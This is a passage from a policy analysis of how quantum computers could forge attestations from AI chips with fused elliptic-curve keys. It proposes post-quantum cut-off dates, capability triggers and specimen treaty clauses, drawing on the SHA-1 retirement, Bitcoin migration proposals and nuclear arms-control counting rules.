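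If the first machine able to break keys is slow, it would threaten the manufacturer's certifying keys and a few chosen chips long before it threatened whole fleets. An authority would therefore need to finish its register of device keys before that machine runs. The number of keys the machine could break would then limit the number of forged replies. If it had been running for a year and could break nine keys in that time, at most about nine replies from a registered fleet of 100,000 chips could be forgeries. The authority could subtract nine from its count and go on using the rest.

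The limit on how many keys could be broken rises every year, because device keys never change and a forger can stockpile the private keys. With a fast machine, the limit soon becomes too high to be useful. A machine built to Google's design could compute the private keys of 1,000 missing chips in about two weeks if they use a 256-bit curve, or in six to twelve weeks if they use P-384.

### Who could forge first

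The first machines will be expensive, so governments or large companies will own them, and a government may be able to direct the companies in its territory. Keeping algorithms secret will not hold other developers back for long. Ivezic counts 63 days between Google's announcement and Schrottenloher's publication of matching circuits. Babbush and colleagues expect research to become less open as machines approach the size needed to break keys, and think that late entrants might catch up quickly, perhaps with stolen designs. They also think the world might first learn of such a machine from thefts on a blockchain.

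This is a serious problem for a treaty because the states with the most AI chips to declare may well be among those with the strongest quantum programmes. The party under inspection could therefore be the one best able to forge attestations. It would have no reason to disclose that ability, and would have an incentive to keep defending attestation in negotiations. A party also can't infer from its own lack of a quantum computer that the other side lacks one. A treaty body would do better to base its allowance for forged chips on the fastest quantum computer any party could plausibly have, including one at a secret site, than on the slower machines on companies' public roadmaps.

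Forged attestation will take longer to undermine smuggling controls. A reseller or small cloud company could not build a machine that can break keys, and while each machine can break only a few keys a year, its owner will have more valuable targets than a single GPU's identity. That would change if a government that wanted restricted chips computed keys for the companies smuggling them in, since every forged reply would help hide a chip it was receiving. It would also change if the owner of a fast machine rented out time on it. Twenty minutes of machine time might then cost less than the chip it helps hide, and ordinary smugglers could afford to forge replies.

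## Setting a date after which proofs no longer count

To prepare for forgery, an authority can announce a cut-off date after which new attestations from legacy chips no longer count as proof. It can do this without knowing who will first forge an attestation, or when. Governments are already setting dates for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography in general. Their schedules are useful models, although most assume that the owner of an old system can upgrade or replace it.

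### The official schedules

In the United States, the main document is Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to "transition all HVAs and high impact systems to use PQC for digital signatures" by 31 December 2031. HVAs are high-value assets, high-impact systems are those whose failure would do severe harm, and PQC is post-quantum cryptography. The deadline for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret encryption key, is a year earlier because stored traffic is already at risk.

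The order excludes national security systems. It affects private companies only through procurement. By 19 December 2026, regulators must propose a rule requiring certain federal contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The order contains no penalties, depends on Congress for funding, and gives nobody a right to sue.

The White House budget office (OMB) followed two days later with memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). It sets out five phases and leaves the remaining civilian systems until 2035, depending on risk and on what suppliers can offer. Agencies must prioritize replacing or decommissioning systems that cannot support post-quantum cryptography (PQC). According to the technical appendix, device attestation "must be migrated to PQC algorithms to prevent device spoofing", the danger that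 AI chips present.

The memorandum covers systems that agencies own or operate, so it doesn't apply to a GPU that a company has exported to Malaysia. It might apply to the Commerce Department's chip-tracking database. If the department ran that database as a high-impact system, it would have to explain after 2031 why it still accepted elliptic-curve signatures from the chips.

NIST's schedule covers the algorithms themselves. The final version of its report IR 8547, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), was released on 27 October 2026. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The draft would have deprecated only the weaker keys, such as RSA-2048, in 2030, but the final version deprecates all approved key sizes, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). This directly affects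 AI chips that use P-384, one of the stronger curves, which would have kept its full approval under the draft until NIST disallowed it.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for US national security systems, has the strictest schedule. Under its CNSA 2.0 programme, new purchases must support post-quantum algorithms from 2027, and by the end of 2030 agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support them, with some exceptions. This is the closest official precedent for chips with fused keys, because it covers hardware that nobody can upgrade.

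| Schedule | Applies to | Earlier dates | Last date | If someone misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14412 and M-26-15 | US civilian agencies | Priority systems: end of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 | No stated penalty |
| NIST IR 8547 | Users of NIST standards | Deprecated after 2030 | Disallowed after 2035 | The system no longer meets NIST standards |
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | US national security systems | New purchases from 2027; phase-out of incapable equipment by end of 2030 | Use required by end of 2031 | The agency needs an exception |
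| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Mainly large organisations and critical infrastructure | Plans by 2028; priority systems by 2031 | 2035 | Nothing: it is guidance |
| EU coordinated roadmap | Member states | Start by end of 2026; high-risk uses by end of 2030 | 2035 for medium-risk uses | Nothing: it is a recommendation |

The end of 2031, the American date for signatures in sensitive systems, is a better starting point than 2035. Owners of legacy chips will probably ask for 2035, since three of the five schedules end then and a fourth allows it for most systems. But The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* reports that NIST intends the years from 2030 to 2035 for lower-risk systems with legacy constraints. A fleet of AI chips has legacy constraints, but it is hard to call it low-risk when the party under inspection may own the quantum computer. The 2031 date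 is a policy choice, not a forecast, and published hardware estimates do not rule out an earlier break.

### Turning NIST's grades into rules for chips

NIST phases out algorithms in stages. The draft of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2024) defines four grades. An acceptable algorithm is one that NIST approves for use under its guidance. A deprecated algorithm is still usable but carries some security risk, and the data owner must decide whether to accept it. Nobody may use a disallowed algorithm for the stated purpose. Legacy use means that an algorithm may only process information that it already protects, for example to check an old signature.

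| NIST grade | Equivalent rule for a chip's attestation |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | A valid, timely reply is enough to show that the chip is present |
| Deprecated | A reply counts only alongside evidence that needs no device key, such as an audit |
| Disallowed | A new reply proves nothing, and the chip moves to the unverified tier |
| Legacy use | A reply that the authority archived earlier remains evidence about the day it was made |

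The "deprecated" grade needs the most adjustment. NIST lets the data owner accept the risk because the data owner would suffer the loss. If a chip's owner forges a reply, the authority suffers the loss, so the authority must decide whether to accept a deprecated reply.

Sources also differ on whether new systems may use deprecated algorithms. Encryption Consulting's *NIST IR 8547 and SP 800-131A*, a vendor's guide, treats them as unacceptable for new federal deployments, which goes further than NIST's definition. The stricter rule is better for chips, because every legacy chip sold after 2030 would add to a fleet that the authority was about to stop trusting.

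Andrew Regenscheid of NIST wrote that one must assume a "disallowed" signature scheme is vulnerable to forgery. He was replying in a public mailing-list thread, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024), whose title misprints the report's number. He also said that the ban does not cover hybrids, which combine an old algorithm with an approved post-quantum one and remain secure even if only the new one is secure.

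A chip that signs with both an elliptic-curve key and an independent post-quantum key should not count as legacy, provided the verifier requires both signatures. If it accepted either one, a forger could fake the elliptic-curve signature and omit the other. The authority's register should record which chips have both keys so that the verifier can check when two signatures are required.

### Keeping old attestations as evidence

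NIST's "legacy use" grade suggests that an authority can keep relying on attestations it collected before the cut-off, as long as it can prove when it received each one. That proof of timing must not depend on RSA or elliptic curves.

A post-quantum time-stamp provides this. The authority could stamp a whole day's reports at once:

1. The authority computes a hash of each report, stored together with the nonce, the certificates, the approved firmware values and the answer from the manufacturer's revocation service.
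2. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains.
3. A time-stamping service signs that last hash and the date with a post-quantum key.

For 100,000 reports this takes 17 rounds, because 2^17 is 131,072. To prove later that a particular report was among them, the authority needs the report, the signed hash and 17 intermediate hashes of 32 bytes each (544 bytes in total). The time-stamping service signs only once a day, so slow signing and large signatures don't matter, and it can use the most conservative signature scheme. OMB lists SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, as a robust fallback that signs slowly and produces signatures of tens of kilobytes.

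Under a treaty, the inspectorate should send each day's final hash to every party, so that nobody can later accuse it of inserting reports.

The archive also protects against a secret break. Suppose an authority learns in 2033 that some government has been able to compute keys since 2030. It can discard the reports stamped since 2030 and keep the earlier ones. If the reports were undated, it would have to discard them all.

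### Why the SHA-1 date held

Organisations may miss a cutoff date, and the body that set it may relax it. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* describes an audit that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, made public in October 2026. None of the 24 large federal agencies had fully completed all three steps the auditors looked for: listing their vulnerable cryptography, estimating the cost of replacing it and testing the replacements. NIST had planned to disallow the weaker RSA and elliptic-curve keys from January 2031, but softened this to deprecation so that organisations could go straight to post-quantum algorithms.

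The retirement of SHA-1, a hash function from 1995, from web certificates is complete, so we can see what eventually worked. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, used to hash each certificate with SHA-1 and sign the hash. An attacker who could make two certificates with the same hash (a collision) could get a harmless one signed and copy its signature to a fraudulent one.

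Researchers showed in 2005 that finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash would take much less work than the algorithm's designers intended. NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010, then moved the date to the end of 2013. In early 2014, most secure websites, including NIST's own, were still using SHA-1 certificates, according to Netcraft, an internet monitoring company.

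Browser makers then set dates of their own. Microsoft announced in 2013 that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 web certificates in 2017. Google announced in 2014 that Chrome would show increasingly severe warnings for sites whose SHA-1 certificates remained valid into 2017. From January 2016, industry rules barred certificate authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates. Chrome stopped accepting the remaining ones in January 2017, Firefox in February and Microsoft's browsers in May. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first real SHA-1 collision on 23 February 2017, about a month after Chrome stopped accepting the certificates.

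Websites lost visitors if they ignored the browsers' date, but lost nothing by ignoring NIST's. Like a browser, an authority that runs its own verifier can refuse replies without anyone's cooperation. However, a chip keeps working after the refusal, so its owner will care only if something else, such as the next export licence, depends on the reply.

Two episodes from the retirement of SHA-1 are warnings for chip regulators. In 2016, after the ban on new SHA-1 certificates, the payment company Worldpay asked for more because thousands of its card terminals could not handle anything newer. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, agreed to a small number. Owners of fused chips would have the same excuse for every chip they hold. Later that year, Mozilla found that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had backdated SHA-1 certificates to evade the ban, and browser makers stopped trusting its new certificates.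 To prevent backdating, a chip regime should rely on the date when the authority received a reply, never on a date supplied by the owner.

### Grading replies instead of revoking chips

Attestation services can already return results between pass and fail. Intel publishes a signed list for each processor model that supports attestation, giving a status to each level of security updates. A verifier compares the processor's reported level with the list and gets a result such as "up to date", "configuration needed", "out of date" or "revoked". The verifier's owner decides whether to accept "out of date". NVIDIA's verification software similarly distinguishes certificates that NVIDIA has permanently revoked from those it has put on hold, and the user can choose to accept the second kind.

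None of these grades means "the signature is valid, but someone with a quantum computer could have made it". An authority could add that grade to its own verifier, which would be better than asking NVIDIA to revoke every legacy certificate, because revocation would also make cloud customers' checks fail. A customer worried about a dishonest technician may reasonably trust a Hopper chip for longer than a treaty body worried about a government should.

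The authority should assign the grade from its register, not from the reply, because a forger controls the reply. It also needs to sign its list of grades with a post-quantum key, or a forger could sign a new list that puts legacy chips back at the top grade.

### A server can be upgraded, a fused key cannot

Most website operators could deal with the SHA-1 deadline by installing a new certificate. The owner of an H100 has no such option, because the certificate vouches for a key that nobody can change. A cut-off would therefore remove the only cheap proof without giving the owner a better one to switch to. The authority would lose as much as the owner, because officials who could check a chip remotely would have to send someone to look at it. Much of the pressure to postpone the date would therefore come from inside the authority.

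A SHA-1 collision attack requires the attacker to prepare both certificates before one is signed, so banning new SHA-1 certificates removed most of the danger. A quantum computer, by contrast, would expose the private keys of chips already in use, so banning new legacy chips would leave the existing ones just as easy to impersonate.

Intel's older processors are a closer parallel. Intel set April 2025 as the end of life for the online service that verified attestations from the first generations of its SGX security feature. Many of those processors could not use the replacement. They still run, but Intel no longer verifies their attestations through that service.

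The time needed to prepare matters more for chips than for servers. The NIST draft cites Mosca's theorem, which says that if data must stay secret for *X* years and migration takes *Y* years, an organisation must start before *X* + *Y* exceeds *Z*, the number of years until a quantum computer can break the keys. An attestation has to hold only until the authority checks it, so *X* is close to zero and the condition becomes *Y* < *Z*. For a chip regime, *Y* is the time it takes to hire inspectors, equip sites and get post-quantum chips into service. If that takes four years and a quantum computer might break the keys at the end of 2031, the work has to start by the end of 2027.

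New sales make the problem worse. Under the March text of the Chip Security Act, a requirement for post-quantum device keys might not come until the end of 2030. A chip sold the month before would have about a year of useful attestation under a 2031 cut-off but might run for several years after it. The regime therefore needs an earlier date for new chips, just as certificate authorities had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates a year before browsers refused them.

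### A specimen clause

The following text could go into a licence condition, or into a treaty annex if "the Authority" is replaced by an inspectorate. The dates are suggestions.

1. *Scope.* A legacy chip is an AI chip that cannot sign its attestations with a post-quantum device key independent of any RSA or elliptic-curve key. The Authority treats a chip as a legacy chip until the manufacturer shows otherwise.
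2. *New chips.* From 1 January 2030, the Authority will not license the first export of a legacy chip.
3. *Corroboration.* From 1 January 2031, the Authority accepts an attestation from a legacy chip only with supporting evidence that does not depend on the device key.
4. *Cut-off.* After 31 December 2031, an attestation from a legacy chip is not proof of its identity, location, configuration or workload. The holder must still answer challenges, and the Authority may inspect if an answer is missing or late.
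5. *Archive.* An attestation received on or before 31 December 2031 remains evidence for the day of receipt if the Authority gave it a post-quantum time-stamp within 24 hours. The Authority may withdraw this status from attestations received after any date on which it finds that someone could already break the keys.
6. *Status of the chip.* After the cut-off, legacy chips belong to the unverified tier. This clause does not require anyone to switch off or scrap a chip.
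7. *Changes.* The Authority may bring any of these dates forward. It may postpone the cut-off once, by no more than twelve months, and must publish its reasons.

The burden of proof in paragraph 1 follows a footnote in OMB's memorandum, which encourages agencies to treat any public-key algorithm as vulnerable unless they know for certain that it is resistant. Manufacturers may soon find it easier to supply the proof. Order 14412 gives the US cybersecurity agency CISA until March 2027 to publish the minimum contents of a cryptographic bill of materials, which lists the cryptography in a product, including its hardware. The Authority could ask for such a list with every licence application.

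Paragraph 4 deliberately stops counting valid replies as proof after 2031 but still treats a missing reply as suspicious, because most smugglers will not have access to a quantum computer by then. Officials may get used to seeing valid replies and start relying on them again. To prevent this, the verifier could show only the failures.

Paragraph 7 fills a gap that Mike Ounsworth pointed out in the mailing-list thread about NIST's draft, which did not give NIST the power to move its dates earlier if quantum computers arrived sooner than expected. Choosing what event should move the date earlier is a separate question from choosing the date. Postponement is limited because the Authority will be short of inspectors in 2031 and tempted to wait.

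A treaty with China would probably also need a jointly agreed list of algorithms, which the parties could amend without renegotiating the treaty. The American schedules define "post-quantum" by NIST's standards, and Order 14412 tells the State Department to encourage other governments to adopt them, but China is developing its own standards.

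## Choosing between a fixed date and a trigger

The alternative to a cut-off date is a capability trigger. This is an agreed event, such as a demonstrated key break, that changes the rules whenever it happens. Until then, the authority keeps accepting attestations from legacy chips.

A fixed date lets everyone plan. Owners know years ahead when the authority will stop accepting their chips' attestations, the authority can hire inspectors in time, and nobody has to prove what a rival state has secretly developed. But the date may be wrong. If the cut-off were the end of 2031 and attestation were not broken until the end of 2035, the authority would have rejected four years of good evidence. If attestation were broken in mid-2030, the authority would accept forgeable attestations for 18 months.

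A trigger avoids paying for inspections before they are needed, which matters because published estimates leave the date of a break so uncertain. But a trigger may come too late, because whoever can break the keys has reason to hide it. Britain kept its wartime reading of Germany's Enigma messages secret, as Truby and Baysal (2026) stress in *Q-Day and the international legal order*. The replacement checks also take months to set up. If a state hid its machine for two years and the authority then needed a year to get inspectors into sites, forged replies would pass for three years.

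### Mosca's inequality, applied to chips

Mosca's inequality adds the time a migration takes to the time data must stay secret, and compares the sum with the time until a quantum computer can break the encryption. The first two are added because, as *Post-Quantum Security* (2024) explains, a company keeps encrypting data with the old method until the last day of its migration.

Because a signature has no secrecy period, *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a method for assessing corporate networks, instead uses the time for which an identity must remain trustworthy. Its margin is *H* = *L* + *M* − *Q*, where *L* is that time, *M* is the time needed to migrate (including any new hardware) and *Q* is the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. If *H* is positive, the migration will finish too late.

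*L* is close to zero for a single attestation, but for a device key that nobody can replace, it is the working life of the chip. If manufacturers need four years to move all their sales to chips with post-quantum device keys, and a chip works for five years, then *L* + *M* is nine years. The network method uses values of 5, 10 and 15 years for *Q*, as planning scenarios rather than predictions, which give margins (*L* + *M* − *Q*) of +4, −1 and −6 years. In the first scenario, the last legacy chips sold would run for four years with forgeable attestations.

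By the same inequality, an authority that uses a demonstrated break as its trigger is exposed for the whole of *M*, because *Q* is zero on the day of the demonstration.

### When the chance of a break is high enough

Nobody knows when a capable machine will arrive (*Q*), so a rule based on probability is more useful. *GAUGE* (2026), a mathematical framework for comparing cryptographic security, shows that the best policy is to migrate once the probability that such a machine exists passes a threshold. Mosca's inequality is the special case in which the arrival date is certain. Any published deadline therefore implies a view about that probability, even if its sponsors never stated one.

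Suppose replacement checks cost $2 million a month and undetected forgery would cost $100 million a month. If *p* is the probability that someone can already forge replies, relying on attestation costs an average of *p* × $100 million a month. The authority should switch to the replacement checks once that exceeds $2 million, which happens when *p* passes 2%. In general, the threshold is the monthly cost of the checks divided by the monthly loss from forgery.

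| Monthly cost of replacement checks | Forgery costs $20 million a month | Forgery costs $100 million a month | Forgery costs $500 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $2 million | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| $10 million | 50% | 10% | 2% |

These figures are illustrations, and the rule depends on what they measure. If forgery caused a single $100 million loss instead of a monthly one, the 2% would apply to the chance of a first forgery in the coming month. That is equivalent to about 22% a year, a much higher threshold.

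The rule also assumes that the new checks catch every forgery and that anyone able to forge replies would do so against this particular regime. If the checks caught only half of the forgeries, the threshold would double to 4%. An export authority worried about ordinary smugglers might also put the chance that the owner of a quantum computer would use it to forge replies from the authority's chips at only one in ten, which would raise the threshold to 40%. A treaty body facing a state with its own quantum programme cannot make that second assumption, so it should switch much earlier than an export authority with the same costs.

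The longer an authority needs to prepare, the lower the value of *p* at which it has to start. If *p* rises from zero by 0.1 percentage points each month, it reaches 2% after 20 months, so an authority that needs a year to prepare has to begin in month 8, when *p* is 0.8%.

Models of when to migrate often give different answers. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison by Baradziej that traces the differences to three choices: how the model represents the arrival of a quantum computer, what discount rate it uses, and whether it counts the interception of encrypted data as a present harm. Interception doesn't matter for attestations, and discounting makes little difference to a decision that the authority can review every month. Most of the argument will therefore be about *p*, and setting a trigger means agreeing in advance what evidence should settle it.

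### Four candidate triggers

| Trigger | Who certifies it | Who can block it | Cause of false alarms | Cause of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone solves a public challenge key | Anyone, in a fraction of a second | Only the solver, by not publishing | The key is short enough for ordinary computers | The solver prefers to keep the ability secret |
| A machine reaches a set number of logical qubits | The builder, or scientists who review its results | The builder, or a government that classifies the work | The machine has the qubits but is too slow or makes too many errors | The machine is secret, or a new method needs fewer qubits |
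| An intelligence agency reports a break | The agency | The agency; in a treaty body, also the accused party | The agency misreads its evidence, or accuses a rival for advantage | The agency protects its source, or uses the break itself |
| An expert panel votes that a break is likely | The panel's members | A party's appointees, if the vote must be unanimous | Members react to rumours or to a purely theoretical attack | Nobody has shown the panel the discovery |

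A challenge key is a public key whose private key nobody has ever known. To make one for an elliptic curve, the authority hashes a published sentence and treats the result as the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. About half of all values have a matching point, and if this one doesn't, the authority adds 1 and tries again. Anyone who later announces the private key must have computed it, and anyone else can check the answer with a single multiplication. An RSA challenge is harder to trust, because whoever makes an RSA key in the ordinary way knows its prime factors.

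Shorter challenge keys are meant to give early warning, but ordinary computers can solve them if they are too short. Solving a 120-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^60 steps, so a thousand GPUs each doing a billion steps a second would finish in about two weeks. A party with a large stock of AI chips could therefore set off the warning whenever it liked. The same GPUs would need more than 30,000 years to solve a 160-bit key.

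The warning may also be too short to act on. *If the Quantum Canary Sings, It's Too Late*, an essay about Bitcoin, argues that bridging a 136-bit gap in key length, roughly that between a 120-bit challenge and Bitcoin's 256-bit keys, takes only twice as many logical qubits and ten times the running time. By the same scaling, a P-384 key takes about eight times as many gates as a 192-bit challenge, so a team that published its solution to the challenge might need only one larger machine to forge attestations.

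An unsolved challenge key is only weak evidence that nobody can break keys. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 4% chance that someone can, and that half of those who could would claim the prize. If nobody claims it, the chance falls to about 2%. But if only one in ten would claim it, which is probably still too high for a government with a secret machine, the chance falls only to 3.6%.

The first days of December 2026 showed how the other triggers might work. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Members of a new expert body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed it within days. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, they concluded that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. This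 suggests that a panel can assess an attack quickly when a published paper describes it.

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. A US official said this was separate from Anthropic's paper, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The agencies did not name the algorithms. They said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration.

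Outsiders drew opposite conclusions. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had attended a private briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography researcher, replied that a break of 256-bit curves was still a hypothesis. Under a treaty triggered by an intelligence finding, the parties would have spent that week arguing over whether the statement counted as one.

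A trigger based on a qubit milestone would not fire if a discovery let ordinary computers break keys. An authority should therefore define its trigger as the ability to forge a legacy chip's signature by any method, and use quantum hardware only as supporting evidence.

Some evidence suggests that NVIDIA's chips are not affected. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points out that the NSA still accepts its 2015 list of algorithms as a stopgap. That list includes P-384, the curve in NVIDIA's documented attestation keys, but not the 256-bit curves. Wang suspects that the NSA knew of a weakness in 256-bit curves by 2015 and kept quiet because it was useful for surveillance. This is a blogger's speculation, but a treaty party could reasonably fear that any agency asked to certify a break would hide it for the same reason.

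An expert panel is the best of the four for judging ambiguous evidence, if it gives a probability rather than a yes or no. If seven members each estimated *p* and the authority used the median, three members acting together could not push the result outside the range of the other four. The panel would still need access to secret findings, and its membership would be disputed. For example, Vadim Lyubashevsky, one of those who assessed Anthropic's attack, works for IBM, which developed the algorithms the attack targets.

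### Bitcoin's argument over the same choice

Bitcoin's developers have been debating dates and triggers in public. Someone with a quantum computer could steal any coins whose public keys are visible. The network could prevent this by refusing old signatures, but that could lock out owners who had not moved their coins.

*Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026), also called Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 361 (BIP-361), proposes a fixed date. It would bar people from sending coins to vulnerable addresses about three years after activation. Two years later, the network would accept old signatures only with extra proof of ownership that a quantum attacker could not supply. Lopp and colleagues argue that nobody can count on seeing an attack begin, because a thief could compute keys and wait weeks or months before moving any coins.

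The Bitcoin migration plan has become gentler. Under Lopp's *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* (2025), anyone who failed to upgrade would certainly have lost access to their funds. The 2026 text describes "additional friction" instead and allows rescue methods. For example, many wallets derive their keys from a secret seed by a one-way step, so the true owner can prove that they know the seed, which a thief with only the private key cannot do. Paradigm's *PACTs* (2026) describes another option, in which holders prepare evidence of ownership before the deadline and use it afterwards. A chip authority could similarly soften its own cut-off date by offering lighter checks afterwards to owners who had let inspectors verify their stock before it.

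In April 2026, BitMEX Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, proposed a trigger instead. Its "canary" is a Bitcoin address made like the challenge key above, and the network would freeze vulnerable coins only if someone spent from it. Supporters would put coins there as a bounty. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Could Avoid a Full Quantum Freeze Under New ‘Canary’ Proposal* reports that BitMEX Research admits the bounty might be too small to attract the first team with a capable machine. That team could try to take the vulnerable coins instead. Stacked Bitcoin's *frozen or stolen* puts these at 6.7 million, worth about $335 billion at the price of $50,000 that Bitcoin reached on 4 December. The same article reports that Adam Back of the company Blockstream wants optional upgrades now and no scheduled freeze.

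None of this is in force. BIP-361 is listed as "Draft" in the official repository, and it depends on a post-quantum signature scheme that the developers have yet to choose. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin’s Post-Quantum Push Gets January Target* confirmed on 4 December that it had no activation date. The day before, nine developers promised to draft post-quantum proposals by the end of January 2027, while saying that they knew of no concrete attacks. If the network activated BIP-361 at the start of 2028, the restriction on old signatures would begin in 2033. *Quantum Horizon* found that a migration begun promptly in 2026 would finish between 2029 and 2031, and that the danger lay in delaying the start until around 2033. It attributes that risk more to governance than to technical limits.

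The case for a fixed date is stronger for chips than for Bitcoin. A Bitcoin thief eventually has to move the coins on a public ledger, but a forged attestation looks exactly like a real one, so an authority waiting for a forgery may never detect it. Setting the date too early also does less harm. A mistaken Bitcoin freeze could cost someone their savings, whereas a chip keeps working after the cut-off, and the main cost is paying for other checks.

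### A date that can only move earlier

The best arrangement is a fixed cut-off date with triggers that can bring it forward but never push it back. If a lack of evidence that the keys were broken could postpone the cut-off, a party that had secretly broken them could gain time by saying nothing. With a fixed latest date, that party gains nothing from secrecy after the cut-off.

The cost of switching too early is also limited. If the authority switched at the end of 2031 and no break came until the end of 2035, it would have spent $2 million a month for 48 months, or $96 million, on checks it did not strictly need. On the figures above, that is less than the cost of one month of undetected forgery.

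Organisations already move their own dates in this way. Cloudflare has brought its target for full post-quantum security forward from 2029 to 2027, as IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the same American warning by telling organisations to keep to its existing date of 1 January 2031. Treaty parties would probably split in the same way, so they need to agree beforehand which events move the date and by how much. The specimen clause in the previous section let the Authority bring its dates forward without saying when it must. These terms would fill the gap:

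1. *Panel.* Every six months, seven experts estimate the probability that someone can forge a legacy chip's attestation. If the median exceeds 2%, the corroboration rule takes effect within 60 days.
2. *Challenge keys.* If anyone solves a challenge key of 160 bits or more, the corroboration rule takes effect at once. If the key has 256 bits or more, so does the cut-off.
3. *Invocation.* Once every two years, any party may bring the corroboration rule into effect for six months without giving reasons. It applies to every party, and the party that invokes it pays the extra cost.
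4. *Silence.* The absence of these events is never a reason to postpone the cut-off.

Paragraph 3 allows a state to act on secret intelligence without revealing its source, and the cost discourages frivolous use. The specimen clause can keep its single postponement of up to twelve months, but only for a shortage of inspectors. Experts cannot estimate as precisely as the 2% threshold in paragraph 1 implies. When their estimates fall on both sides of it, the authority should lean towards switching, since a false alarm that lasted a year would cost only $24 million. Repeated false alarms would also make the parties less willing to act on a real one, which is a reason to have a panel interpret ambiguous news.

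These triggers help only if the replacement checks are ready early. An authority that has trained its inspectors and gained access to sites by the end of 2029 can bring the cut-off forward by up to two years. If it plans to be ready only in December 2031, it will learn from a trigger in 2030 that its evidence is worthless but have nothing to use instead.

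## Counting chips that cannot be checked one by one

An authority that caps how much computing a party may hold still has to decide how much to count for legacy chips after the cut-off date, when their replies are no longer accepted as proof. Negotiators of nuclear treaties had a similar problem, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads are on the missile inside. They solved it with counting rules, which assign an agreed number to every item of a type, regardless of what each one holds. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow did this in different ways, and each gave the parties reasons to change what they built or kept.

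### SALT II: one test counts for the whole type

SALT II (the 1979 *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) limited heavy bombers and missile launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes. Each side could have 2,400 in total, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Launchers of missiles with MIRVs (multiple warheads that can each hit a different target) had tighter limits.

The United States and the Soviet Union could each watch the other's missile tests and photograph its launchers, but could not see which silos held MIRVed missiles. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a party had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, except those used for tests and training. They also counted every intercontinental missile launcher in two areas of the Soviet Union, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed.

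A party that wanted a lower count had to make the differences between its weapons visible. Observers had to be able to tell from the outside whether any launcher built or converted after the treaty took effect was for MIRVed missiles. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers, so that observers could see they were unable to serve as bombers. Weapons in storage or under repair still counted until their owner dismantled or destroyed them by agreed procedures.

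The main weakness of the SALT agreements was what they counted. *SALT Treaties* notes that the first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of launchers but did not restrict MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, so the number of warheads kept growing. A cap on the number of AI chips would similarly encourage parties to replace old chips one for one with much faster ones, so the cap should limit total performance.

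Neither country ratified SALT II, though both broadly kept to its limits for several years.

### START I: a fixed number for each missile

The 1991 START treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limited warheads directly, to 6,000 on each side. The parties agreed on a number of warheads for each existing type of missile and counted that number for every deployed missile of the type. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* treats a "warhead" as a unit of account, not a physical object. Inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than its assigned number, but a missile that carried fewer still counted in full. An empty launcher was counted as if it held a missile.

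A party might test a new type of large missile with only one or two warheads to get a low count, so the treaty set a minimum for new types. The minimum was 40% of the weight the missile could carry, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it and rounded down. If a missile could carry 1,100 kg and its lightest tested warhead weighed 100 kg, it counted as having at least four warheads, however few its owner had tested.

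The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although each could carry up to 20. The first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each, although each could carry up to 16. The rule could therefore leave 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons uncounted. Any further bombers counted at the largest load their type was equipped to carry, a compromise that answered Soviet complaints about undercounting. In *New START* (2010), Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, attributes the reduced counts to Washington's long-held argument that bombers are less destabilising than missiles because they are slower and their commanders can recall them.

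By 2009 the missile rule gave warhead counts well above the numbers deployed. The United States had removed many warheads from its missiles, but the treaty limited the credit it could get for this. Pifer reports that it counted as having more than 5,900 warheads when it had deployed about 2,200. Russia counted as having almost 3,900 and probably had 2,600 to 2,700. The rule overstated the American force by a factor of about 2.7 and the Russian force by about 1.5, so the error was larger for the country that had removed more warheads.

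### New START: real loads, checked by inspectors

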